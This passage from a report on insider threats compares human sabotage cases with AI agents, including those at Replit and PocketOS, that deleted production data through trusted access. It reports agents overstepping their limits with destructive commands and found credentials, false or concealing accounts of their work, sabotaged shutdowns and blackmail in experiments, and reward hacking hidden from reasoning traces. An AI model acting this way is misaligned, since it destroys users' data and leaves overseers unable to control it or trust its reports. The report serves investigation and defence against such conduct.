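Other consequences were still unresolved in 2026. The Department for Work and Pensions had separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support. In July, *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reported that the reviews of those cases were running late. In October, *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (Rose, 2026) reported that the board that advises on compensation was worried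 that legal regulators lacked the powers to investigate the lawyers involved.

### Which checks would have helped

| Case | Early explanation | Best-supported explanation | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | A mistake, then a "pattern of error" | A misunderstanding of the software | Finding what the deletions had in common |
| FAA | Unknown, with no sign of an attack | An accident during a repair | Comparing the deletion with the assigned work |
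| Siemens | Ordinary bugs | Planted faults with set dates | Having someone else read the code |
| Post Office | Theft by branch operators | False shortfalls in the accounts | Testing the accounting system |

Testing the recording system would have helped most at the Post Office. An examiner could have put known transactions through a test branch, interrupted the connection, pressed keys twice and compared the totals with the cash. To investigate an actual shortfall at a branch, the examiner could have asked Fujitsu for every known error and every remote change affecting that branch. A failed test would have given the defense the evidence it lacked, though passing wouldn't have proved the accounts right, since some faults appear only in rare conditions.

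Even when accounting software is very reliable, most accusations based on it can be false. Suppose a company has 10,000 branches that balance their accounts every month, and its software creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts in 5,000. The software is right 99.98% of the time, but it still creates 24 false shortfalls a year. If eight operators a year also steal, about the annual number of convictions before 1999, then the software causes 24 of the 32 shortfalls, or 75%. The error rate is invented, but the example shows why a court needs to know what share of shortfalls are false, not just that the system usually works.

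Testing the Siemens spreadsheet would have meant running a copy with the computer's clock set forward, as Greg Olson did with Omega's server. In Dallas, opening a sample of the moved files with the old archive disconnected would have revealed the missing contents before anyone deleted anything. That would have prevented the loss but wouldn't have helped anyone judge the technician's intent afterwards.

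When the same kind of loss turns up among hundreds of people who don't know one another, a shared cause is more likely than hundreds of separate decisions to steal. The rise in convictions should have made the Post Office suspect a shared cause, but it wasn't conclusive, because a new accounting system might also catch thieves whom paper records had missed. To tell the difference, investigators could have looked for the money in operators' bank accounts and spending, and checked whether shortfalls clustered after software updates or particular kinds of transaction. Someone handling one prosecution at a time could easily miss patterns in either kind of evidence.

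Repetition alone doesn't reveal intent, though suspicion naturally falls on a person involved in every loss. The Dallas technician and Tinley both caused trouble more than once. The technician's errors followed from one misunderstanding of the archive, and he asked the software company to correct it. Tinley left the cause in place each time he made a repair, and set the date of the next failure. Siemens could have discovered this by asking a second programmer what each repair had changed.

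Asking who benefited each time the fault recurred would have led straight to Tinley, because Siemens paid him each time. But honest contractors also earn money from repairing bad software, so payment is only a reason to examine the repairs. In Dallas, the obvious beneficiaries were defendants. One murder suspect left jail on bond because prosecutors couldn't quickly confirm that the evidence in his case was intact. Investigators could reasonably check whether the technician knew any defendant, but without such a connection, the defendants' benefit isn't evidence of his intent. Nobody obviously gained from the FAA outage.

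At the Post Office, the same question should have cast doubt on the accusations. Many operators covered the shortfalls with their own money, which would be odd if they had been stealing. Investigators also needed to ask who benefited from trusting the record. The Post Office was the alleged victim, brought the prosecutions, and depended on Horizon across its whole network, so it had reasons to resist the idea that the system was faulty, even if nobody there intended to convict innocent people. An outside examiner would have been better placed to run the tests.

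For the directory deleted at 23:40, the investigator should first check, without using the log, whether the files are gone and when a colleague last opened one. The investigator can then delete a harmless test directory from a known account and see what the log records. If the log shows the wrong account or time, the administrator may have had nothing to do with the deletion. The investigator should also list everyone who can alter the log, including the software company's support staff, and compare its entries with a record that none of them can change.

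## AI agents that caused harm with trusted access, and how their intent was judged

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools and credentials someone has given it. Programmers use agents to edit code, run commands and manage databases, often with the same access they have themselves. When an agent deletes the wrong data, investigators ask much the same questions as they would about the administrator at 23:40, but the evidence is different. An agent has no bonus, badge or personnel file, but its operator can often keep everything it read and wrote before the deletion, and rerun it to see whether it does the same thing.

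### Replit: a deletion during a code freeze

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days, and both the app and its database of business contacts were on Replit. He told the agent to "freeze" the code, or stop making changes, and came back to find that it had erased the database. He had also told it to "always show all proposed changes before implementing," according to SFist (2025).

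Those instructions were only text, and nothing in Replit's system stopped an agent working on development from changing the production database, which held the live data. The agent therefore had the access it needed to delete the data, but not Lemkin's permission. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced afterward that the company would automatically separate development and production databases.

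When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes another reply, in which the agent admitted "a catastrophic error in judgment." The agent also wrote that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later reported that the rollback worked, in a post that LatestLY reproduces.

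Lemkin thought the agent had either made up this answer or not known about the recovery options. The agent's log could help show which, by recording whether it had checked Replit's documentation. According to the documentation, as quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. Deception would be more plausible if the agent had opened that page and then denied that a rollback would work. If it had never checked, the answer was probably a guess. A rollback also includes the "AI conversation context", according to the documentation, so restoring the database before saving the conversation may erase part of the evidence.

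*Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, states that the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error." The false records alone don't establish that purpose, because coding agents also invent records to test apps. An investigator would need to know when the agent created the records, whether anyone had asked for test data, and whether the agent presented the records as real.

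Masad treated the deletion as Replit's failure. He called it "unacceptable", offered Lemkin a refund, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan changes without making them.

### PocketOS: one command and nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. On April 24, 2026, an agent from the software company Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database while doing a routine task in the staging environment (a copy of the system for testing), according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

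The agent had found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. To do this, it used an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, which it had found in a file unrelated to its task. The Daily WTF quotes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, as writing that the company had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions.

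The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the command deleted them too. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026) reports that the newest backup PocketOS could recover by itself was three months old.

Each step served the agent's task, although investigators would probably have suspected sabotage if an employee had searched unrelated files for a password and used it to destroy a database and its backups. Badaczewski similarly used a colleague's login and a forbidden list of passwords to get a license renewed on time. One command deleted both the database and the backups, so the loss of the backups isn't a separate sign of malice. It would be more revealing if the agent had read Railway's warning that wiping a volume deletes its backups and still sent the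 command.

Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it produced what he called a confession, listing the safety rules it had violated. It admitted guessing instead of verifying and breaking explicit rules against destructive actions, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* advised caution about some of the details because they came from the chatbot itself.

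Crane mainly blamed other companies. His post, which appears in the forum thread *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, opens by referring to "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors." Abdelwahab replied for Railway that its API had done what it always did when it received a valid token. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route the agent used had no such delay.

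Railway recovered all the data and added the delay to that route. Tom's Hardware read Railway's explanation as an admission of some blame. Crane is also partly to blame, because he hadn't checked what his own token could do.

### Amazon and Meta

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour interruption in December, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment." Amazon blamed "user error" and misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. It said the event affected only a cost-management service in one region.

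Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that AI's involvement was a coincidence, according to The Decoder. A spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

Amazon's account and the newspaper's could both be right, because Amazon was explaining why Kiro had the access and the newspaper's sources were describing how Kiro used it. A person can make an error by giving an agent too much access, but that doesn't explain why the agent deleted the environment. In the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator. On that view, almost anything an agent does wrong counts as user error.

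Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in this interpretation, but its claim that any tool could have caused the outage can be tested. Engineers could give several tools the same task and the same excessive permissions in a copy of the system, then count how often each one deletes the environment. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems, which is sensible under either account.

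In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyze a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted an answer without authorization, and a second employee followed its advice. For nearly two hours, unauthorized employees could reach sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder, which cites The Information. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity level and said it had found no misuse of the data.

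The post was labeled as AI-generated, which is slight evidence against concealment, although software may have added the label automatically. The exposure also required an employee to act on the agent's bad advice. Among the categories used for human insiders, that employee is closest to a mistaken insider. The employee would perhaps be a deceived insider if the agent had set out to mislead, but there is no evidence that it did.

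OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) calls Meta's agent "rogue". OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) says the agent "mistakenly" deleted the data, though it had broken explicit rules and used a token meant for something else. Both summaries were generated by AI, and a count of "rogue" agents based on such entries would reflect how the summaries were worded.

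### More deletions in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy some files, correct the copies and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten similar jobs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. While clearing out the old environment, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files. It was supposed to delete only roughly 7,300 of them. The other 48,218 were working files.

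This is very similar to the Dallas police case, in which a technician misunderstood placeholders for archived files. A single misunderstanding explains both the intended and the unintended deletions, so there is no need to infer malice. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same cause, referring to the pointers as "junctions".

The agent then wrote to tell the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. A warning like this is more useful than an apology because it points to damage that someone can check. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes the deletion as alleged, and the developer's original post is no longer online.

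On November 4, while renumbering pages, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes belonging to William Baude, a professor at the University of Chicago. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not access. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a much more expensive loss caused by an agent with access to a production server.

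Cyera, which sells AI security products, counts 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely over the same period. Investigators who rule out an attacker must still determine whether the agent misunderstood its task, ignored a rule or was pursuing some other end.

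### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. When Lemkin asked his agent for an explanation, the preceding text included his instructions, the deletion and his complaints. An apology was a likely continuation whatever had caused the deletion. The model could use the conversation to work out which rules it had broken, but the conversation didn't contain a record of the calculations that produced the delete command.

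The explanation might still be right. People also give unreliable accounts of their own motives, and investigators check those accounts against other evidence. They can do the same with the parts of a model's confession that are checkable. They can compare a list of broken rules with the agent's instructions, and they can test a claim that data is gone by trying to restore it. The Replit agent's claim proved false when tested this way. Investigators have no comparable way to check whether the agent "panicked".

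Investigators can also test how much a confession depends on the question. They could save the conversation up to the deletion, then ask the model in one copy why it ignored the rules and in another why it believed it was deleting test data. If the model admits to disobedience in the first and to an honest mistake in the second, neither answer is good evidence of its intent. They could also give the conversation to a different model and ask it to explain the deletion as if it had deleted the data itself. A nearly identical confession would suggest that an outsider could have written the original from the same text.

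In the forum thread about PocketOS, one user argued that a model can't confess and compared its answer to a message from a tarot deck. Another thought "confess" was accurate enough if it meant only that the program had listed the rules it broke when asked. A third suggested recreating the deletion in an isolated copy with fake production data, which is the only one of the three responses that would produce new evidence about the cause.

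### Action logs and reasoning traces

An agent's action log lists its commands, the files it opened and the responses it received. Investigators can build a timeline from it, as they would in a human case. If the log also preserves all the text the agent received, they can see what it had been reading when it sent the harmful command, and nobody had a comparable record for the GitLab engineer.

The log doesn't include everything a model may have learned in training. Even if the agent at PocketOS never opened Railway's documentation during the task, it might have seen the warning about backups in its training data, so the log alone couldn't prove that it lacked the information.

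A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working out what to do, before or between its actions. If an agent wrote "this directory contains old test files" just before deleting it, that would be evidence of an honest mistake. If it wrote that the files were live and their owner would object, that explanation would be much weaker. Because the model writes the trace before the deletion, it can't be a reaction to a complaint about the loss. But the trace is still generated text, and training can make it less informative.

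In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that get a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the beginning of the run to 36.4% by the end. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses this result to explain why Google doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

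Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which the model's reasoning was exposed to a penalty. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

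A calculation shows what this does to the value of an innocent-looking trace. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a model took a shortcut or didn't, and that a model that took none never mentions one. The chance of a shortcut after reading a trace that mentions none is

share of shortcuts left unmentioned ÷ (share of shortcuts left unmentioned + 1)

With 11.2% unmentioned, this gives about 10%, and with 36.4% it gives about 27%. A clean trace is therefore much less reassuring at the end of the run than at the beginning. The run was small and not part of any production model, so these percentages don't apply to Gemini 4 Argon or to the agents at Replit and PocketOS. They do show that investigators need to know how a developer trained a model before they rely on a clean trace from it.

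Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what appears in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the relevant test didn't exist yet. This ability doesn't prove that the model used it in a particular incident, but it makes the lack of an incriminating sentence weaker evidence of innocence.

### Testing whether an agent recognized the problem

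A trace may not show whether an agent recognized that an action was forbidden. Investigators can stop a copy of the agent just before the harmful command, give it the same information, and ask it repeatedly whether its instructions permit the command. If the copy nearly always answers no, the original agent had enough information to recognize that the command was forbidden. If the copy usually answers yes, the instructions may have been unclear, or the agent may have misunderstood them.

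This is only indirect evidence of awareness, because a model may apply a rule when asked about it but fail to use it during a long task. After sending the command, the PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken, but that doesn't show that it considered them beforehand. Investigators face much the same difficulty with a person who skips a familiar check when tired.

Developers now examine such behavior before they release models. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes an assessment of "specification gaming, cheating and overreach." Overreach, in which an agent does more than its user authorized, is closest to the PocketOS case. Dragan and Popa reported that the model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. The first result makes deliberate sabotage of monitoring less likely, but an agent can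 pass such a test and still delete a database by overreaching to finish a task.

### Replaying a deletion with one thing changed

In a replay, investigators restore an isolated copy of the system to its state before the incident and run the agent again, sometimes changing one thing. They can't do this with a person, who would remember the first attempt. They need many runs because a model can respond differently to the same instructions.

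Suppose an agent, instead of the administrator, deleted the shared directory at 23:40. Its instructions were to free disk space before midnight by removing old test data, and the live directory was called "projects-test". The agent had also read an email about a plan to replace it with a newer model. Investigators might suspect that it misunderstood the directory's name, rushed, or reacted to the email, and they could test all three explanations. The results below are invented.

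| Change from the original | Runs in which the agent deleted the live directory |
|---|---|
| None | 124 of 200 |
| The instructions explain that "projects-test" holds live files | 0 of 200 |
| The instructions have no midnight deadline | 118 of 200 |
| The email about replacement is missing | 121 of 200 |

Explaining the name ended the deletions, while removing the deadline or the email made differences small enough to be due to chance. This supports the view that the name confused the agent, but doesn't prove it, because an agent with some reason to destroy the files might still obey a clear warning to leave them alone.

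Suppose a warning would stop the deletions 90% of the time if the agent was confused and 30% of the time if it had another aim. If investigators first thought the two explanations equally likely, seeing the deletions stop after the warning would raise the chance of confusion to 75%. They could learn more by keeping the warning and making the replacement email more prominent. If the agent then deleted files it had correctly identified as live, confusion over the name couldn't explain those deletions.

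The copy must use the same model version, tools and earlier conversation, or the replay may show how a different agent behaves. The copy must also be realistic, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would with a real database.

### Shutdown resistance: self-preservation or unclear instructions?

The best-known use of this method concerns agents that interfere with their own shutdown. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could finish.

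One possible explanation was that the models were trying to preserve themselves. According to BlueDot, an organization that trains people in AI safety, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained the behavior better. The models had been told to finish the problems, and shutting down would prevent that.

The DeepMind team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions of a similar setup. In the first four, the team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

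| Version | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| The shutdown notice arrives without warning | 7% |
| The instructions warn of a shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
| The instructions also give shutdown priority over everything else | 100% |
| In addition, they state that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown notice arrives after the model has finished its task | 100% |

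The 7% figure makes the original behavior look worse than it was, because much of the noncompliance was an attempt to submit answers early, save results or read the relevant files. In the second version, though, some of the remaining 16% of runs included attempts to disable the shutdown script.

The traces also supported confusion as an explanation. In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those runs, it expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge, compared with 33% in the first version. When the team gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini the clearest instructions, neither model tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

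The third version gave shutdown priority. It also told the model to keep asking for problems, because in some earlier runs the model had apparently tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing. Both changes make the instructions clearer, so the result still favors confusion as the explanation, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

A model that complies in all of 1,000 runs may still fail in later ones. When an event doesn't happen in n independent runs, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is 0.3% for 1,000 runs and 0.6% for 500. At 0.3%, a company that ran an agent 10,000 times a day would see about 30 failures a day.

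Palisade got less reassuring results. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that resistance fell but didn't disappear when models were told that allowing shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction." The DeepMind team tried Palisade's instructions in its own setup and found that they worked less well than the team's own, which it took as further evidence that behavior depends heavily on wording. That is reasonable, but uncertainty about priorities is a weaker explanation when a model still resists after being told which instruction takes priority.

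Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. How often they did this depended partly on the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown. To the researchers' surprise, models were consistently less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives before the user's request.

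Palisade and DeepMind disagree less about motive than their argument might suggest. Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the behavior to a general will to survive, and that they also thought a drive to complete the task explained much of it. The DeepMind team accepted that its results did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but concluded that this setup was too sensitive to wording to measure one.

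The results of an Anthropic experiment are harder to explain by conflicting instructions. In a simulated company, most of the models tested resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal and their only conflict with the company was its plan to replace them. The researchers couldn't tell how much of this behavior came from a desire for self-preservation, from bad reasoning about the company's interests, or from suspicion that the scenario was fake.

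### Measuring a model's internal activity

Investigators with access to a model's internal workings have another source of evidence, which doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. As a model processes and generates text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize patterns in them. For example, they might train it to distinguish between cases where they know the model gave a false answer despite having the correct one and cases where it answered truthfully.

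Investigators could then apply the probe to the moment when Replit's agent wrote that a rollback was impossible. If the pattern resembled those recorded during known falsehoods, deception would become more likely. But the probe may be detecting something that accompanied deception in its training examples, such as words about secrecy or blame. Before relying on it, investigators should test it on honest mistakes that use the same words and measure its false alarm rate.

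Researchers can also suppress the suspicious pattern and replay the incident. If the agent stops giving the false answer, the pattern may have helped to cause it. They should also try suppressing unrelated patterns of similar strength, because almost any large disturbance could change what a model writes. These tests require the exact model, so researchers often have to rely on the company that built it, which may share the blame.

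These measurements supplement replays but can't be used to read a motive directly. DeepMind's interpretability team specializes in the inside of models, yet it found the main evidence for its shutdown study by reading the traces and changing the instructions.

### Whether "intent" applies to a model

The forum user who compared a confession to a tarot reading was raising a broader philosophical objection. When investigators say that Thomas intended to harm ClickMotive, they mean that he knew what his changes would do and wanted that result. A language model can write "I wanted to destroy the database" without having knowledge or wants in that sense. If it has neither, asking whether it deleted the database maliciously may be a mistake.

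One reply is that investigators never observe a person's wants directly either. They infer those wants from preparation, concealment and responses to circumstances, and they can test for the same patterns in an agent. They can check whether it takes preparatory steps that are useful only for the harmful result, whether it gives a false account to the person who could stop it when its own records contain the correct one, and whether it causes the damage more often when the damage would help it reach a goal. They can do this without deciding whether the model has experiences or real desires.

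Investigators can still misread these tests by inferring more about motive than the results support. Fortune (2026) describes research from the University of California in which AI models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing patterns from human data, have an aversion to harming other agents, or even have "something resembling AI solidarity." The behavior became more common when models knew other models were in the scenario. That finding is consistent with all three explanations, so it doesn't establish solidarity.

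Researchers who agree that a model is following its instructions can disagree about how reassuring that is. Some see an important difference between a goal the user supplies and one the model carries from task to task, because clearer instructions could correct the user's goal. Others reply that avoiding shutdown is useful for so many tasks that capable agents may keep resorting to it, even if none of them has a lasting wish to survive. They expect a clear instruction to stop only the behavior it mentions, not related ones.

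An investigator can test that prediction too. If an agent stops deleting "projects-test" after learning that the directory is live, the next replay should use a directory with a different name, no warning, and clear signs that people are using it. If the agent checks before deleting that directory, it has learned something more general from the instructions than to leave "projects-test" alone.

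## Which insider practices carry over to AI agents

An investigator can replay an agent's deletion only if someone recorded what the agent had read and the logs distinguish the agent from the administrator whose account it used. Security teams have long dealt with similar problems with employees. Some of their practices work on agents almost unchanged, but others assume a person with a history and something to lose.

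### Is an agent an insider?

Insiders are usually people, but some security practitioners extend the term to anything an organization trusts with access. Vectra AI's *In the AI era, insider threats are not just human, they're artificial* argues that trust, not malicious intent, makes an agent an insider. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, published a sponsored post from the training company QA with a similar argument. Agents often work with the permissions of the employee using them, and they can do enormous damage without a motive. Both companies sell security services or training, but the point about access is sound. It is useful for deciding what to protect, but not for working out why an agent deleted a particular directory.

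Others look for intent in the people who configure and instruct the agent. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, accept that an AI system can be an insider but doubt that current models intend to deceive. In an experiment they discuss, a model traded on an inside tip, although it had been told that management disapproved of such trades, and then hid the reason from its manager. In their view, the model had a goal of making money, and nothing in the prompt connected the disapproval to that goal. If so, the fault lay in the instructions, though this explains the trade better than it explains the false report to the manager. Martin and Mercer also allow that something like intent could emerge in a model without anyone designing or requesting it.

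In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) urge the US government to treat models in sensitive jobs as potential insider risks. They cite experiments in which models sabotaged work, lied about it or tried to escape oversight, but caution that bad behavior in adversarial tests doesn't mean a model will behave that way at work. They also note that many government insider programs cover only "a person," and call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. That may be true of the damage, but the evidence differs because investigators can rerun a model but not an employee.

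*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an "agentic insider threat", an agent that acts against people's wishes because of a goal it acquired in training, and argues that no test before deployment can detect one. That conclusion follows from the survey's definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly when tested, and is not evidence of how common such agents are.

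These views lead to much the same precautions. They differ over whether an investigator who has ruled out bad instructions and outside attackers should consider anything besides error. Considering whether the agent was pursuing a goal of its own adds little work, because the records needed to test for that are also needed to test the other explanations.

### Precautions that work whatever the agent was doing

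Most of the evidence for the practices below comes from incidents, because few researchers have compared organizations that use them with organizations that don't.

A separate account for each employee lets an investigator connect an action to a person, unless someone shares a password, as Durenleau did. If an agent used the administrator's account, the log for 23:40 would contain his name whether he or the agent sent the command. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, linked to the person it is working for. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, propose a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to show how companies could do this with existing standards such as OAuth, which uses tokens to give software limited rights to act for a user.

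Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task. Investigators need at least an identifier for each run, because ten copies of an agent can work under one name at the same time. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft drew more than 600 responses, but that NIST's project was still only planned in November 2026.

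Logs are most useful when the person or agent they describe can't alter them. For an agent, the system that carries out a command should write the log entry, and the agent should have no permission to change it. Booth and colleagues also ask how agents could log their intent in a tamper-proof way. This is much harder, because the model writes the statement of intent, and even an unaltered statement may not match what the model actually intended.

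An agent's own report can't replace the log. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file used in a training run. It then posted a status report saying the run had succeeded, without mentioning the replacement.

Minimal permissions limit what an AI agent can do, just as they limit a careless or vengeful employee. They are harder to set for an agent because, as Booth and colleagues point out, nobody can fully predict which actions its task will require. The token that PocketOS's agent found shows what can happen when a permission is broader than its owner realizes. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an assistant booking gym classes in Australia reserved them earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another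 customer from a waiting list, a change it couldn't undo. If the booking system had let the assistant change only its own user's bookings, the other customer would have kept their place.

Permissions also tend to grow. Employees keep old access when they change jobs. Martin and Mercer suggest that an agent could persuade a manager to extend its access by reporting that it can't finish its work otherwise. Someone other than the agent's user should check requests for more access.

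A second approval can stop both sabotage and mistakes. For agents, the system has to enforce it, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first, as Lemkin discovered when using Replit. The Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and four other agencies issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on May 1, 2026. According to TechInformed, the guidance recommends requiring human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The reviewer needs to see the exact command and target, since almost anyone would approve a request that only said "clean up old files?" Some coding agents have a setting, which ISACA's post calls "YOLO mode," that skips approval prompts.

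A second copy of the same model is a poor substitute for a human reviewer because it can make the same mistakes as the first, however carefully it checks. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent proposes ten wrong deletions in a month and an independent reviewer catches nine of them. If a copy of the agent reviews them instead and shares its misunderstanding in eight cases, at least eight wrong deletions get through.

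Backups protect a company only if the person or agent deleting the data can't also delete the backups. Lloyd had collected Omega's backup tapes, and PocketOS's backups were in the volume its agent deleted. Professor Baude recovered his notes because Claude couldn't reach the old versions in Dropbox. A company should assume that an agent may use any password it can find, and should therefore keep backup credentials where the agent can't read them.

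Companies should also end access promptly. The Akhter brothers' employer disabled one account but overlooked an open connection. An agent can have several tokens, scheduled jobs and running copies, and some of these may keep working after its conversation is stopped. Booth and colleagues list SCIM, an existing standard that could help companies create, update and revoke agents' identities across many systems. The company also has to cancel any credentials the agent found or created for itself, and the company will know about those only if it logged them.

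### Baselines, interviews and near-miss reports

Investigators compare an employee's actions with what that employee and their colleagues normally do. But agents have no normal working hours, and a software update can change their behavior overnight. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the company later wrote that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem together. An agent's record from before an update may therefore be a poor guide to what is normal after it.

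Comparing agents with one another can also mislead. If 500 copies of one model misread the same directory name, each will look normal beside the others. A better baseline compares an agent's actions with its assigned task and is rebuilt for each new version. For example, it might flag any deletion outside the directories named in the task. Nobody has shown how many false alarms this would raise, and detectors for human insiders raise a great many.

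Interviews with AI agents need different questions, ones whose answers investigators can check. In the simulation with the replaced file, the project lead asked Gemini whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary left out any local changes. Gemini then disclosed the replacement. Its answers were useful because she could check them against the files. Gemini also wrote that it had "actively hid my actions to avoid detection". That claim is much harder to check and has the same weaknesses as the confessions at Replit and PocketOS.

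Near-miss reports depend on people being willing to admit mistakes. An agent doesn't fear for its job, but it may still fail to report its mistakes. One agent told its user at once that it had broken something, while Gemini disclosed its change only when asked. Companies can collect many of an agent's near misses without its help by recording the commands that a permission check blocked or a reviewer refused. They should be careful about penalizing an agent during training for what it writes about its errors, because Google's accidental experiment suggests that this can teach a model to leave things out.

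User reports are still necessary because a harmful command may pass every check. Ezell and colleagues found that public incident databases rely on news stories and voluntary submissions, which usually leave out the agent's logs.

### History, punishment and grievance

Employers check an applicant's work history, criminal record and associates. Martin and Mercer look for equivalents in a model's published documentation, test results and training data. They suggest that an organization such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep a record of models' wrongdoing. One advantage of a test result over a person's history is that it applies to every copy of the same version in the same setup. But it may not apply to the next version, and a company can quickly change an agent's behavior by rewriting its instructions. Research on models' personalities has been patchy so far, and the evidence on employees'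 personalities is also weak.

Punishment deters people because they expect to be around to suffer it. An agent has no salary or freedom to lose, and retraining repairs it rather than deterring it. Martin and Mercer would instead deter outsiders who might manipulate an agent. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, thinks the law may eventually need to give AI systems duties and incentives. That would work only if agents responded to the incentives as intended, and shutting an agent down, the obvious penalty, has had alarming results in experiments.

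Looking for a grievance is the most complicated of these practices to apply to AI agents. An agent doesn't spend months resenting a small bonus, so searching for a history of resentment will probably be a waste of time. But most of the saboteurs in the Secret Service and CERT study acted after a specific event, and researchers can test whether events trigger harmful behavior in models too.

### Testing for triggers

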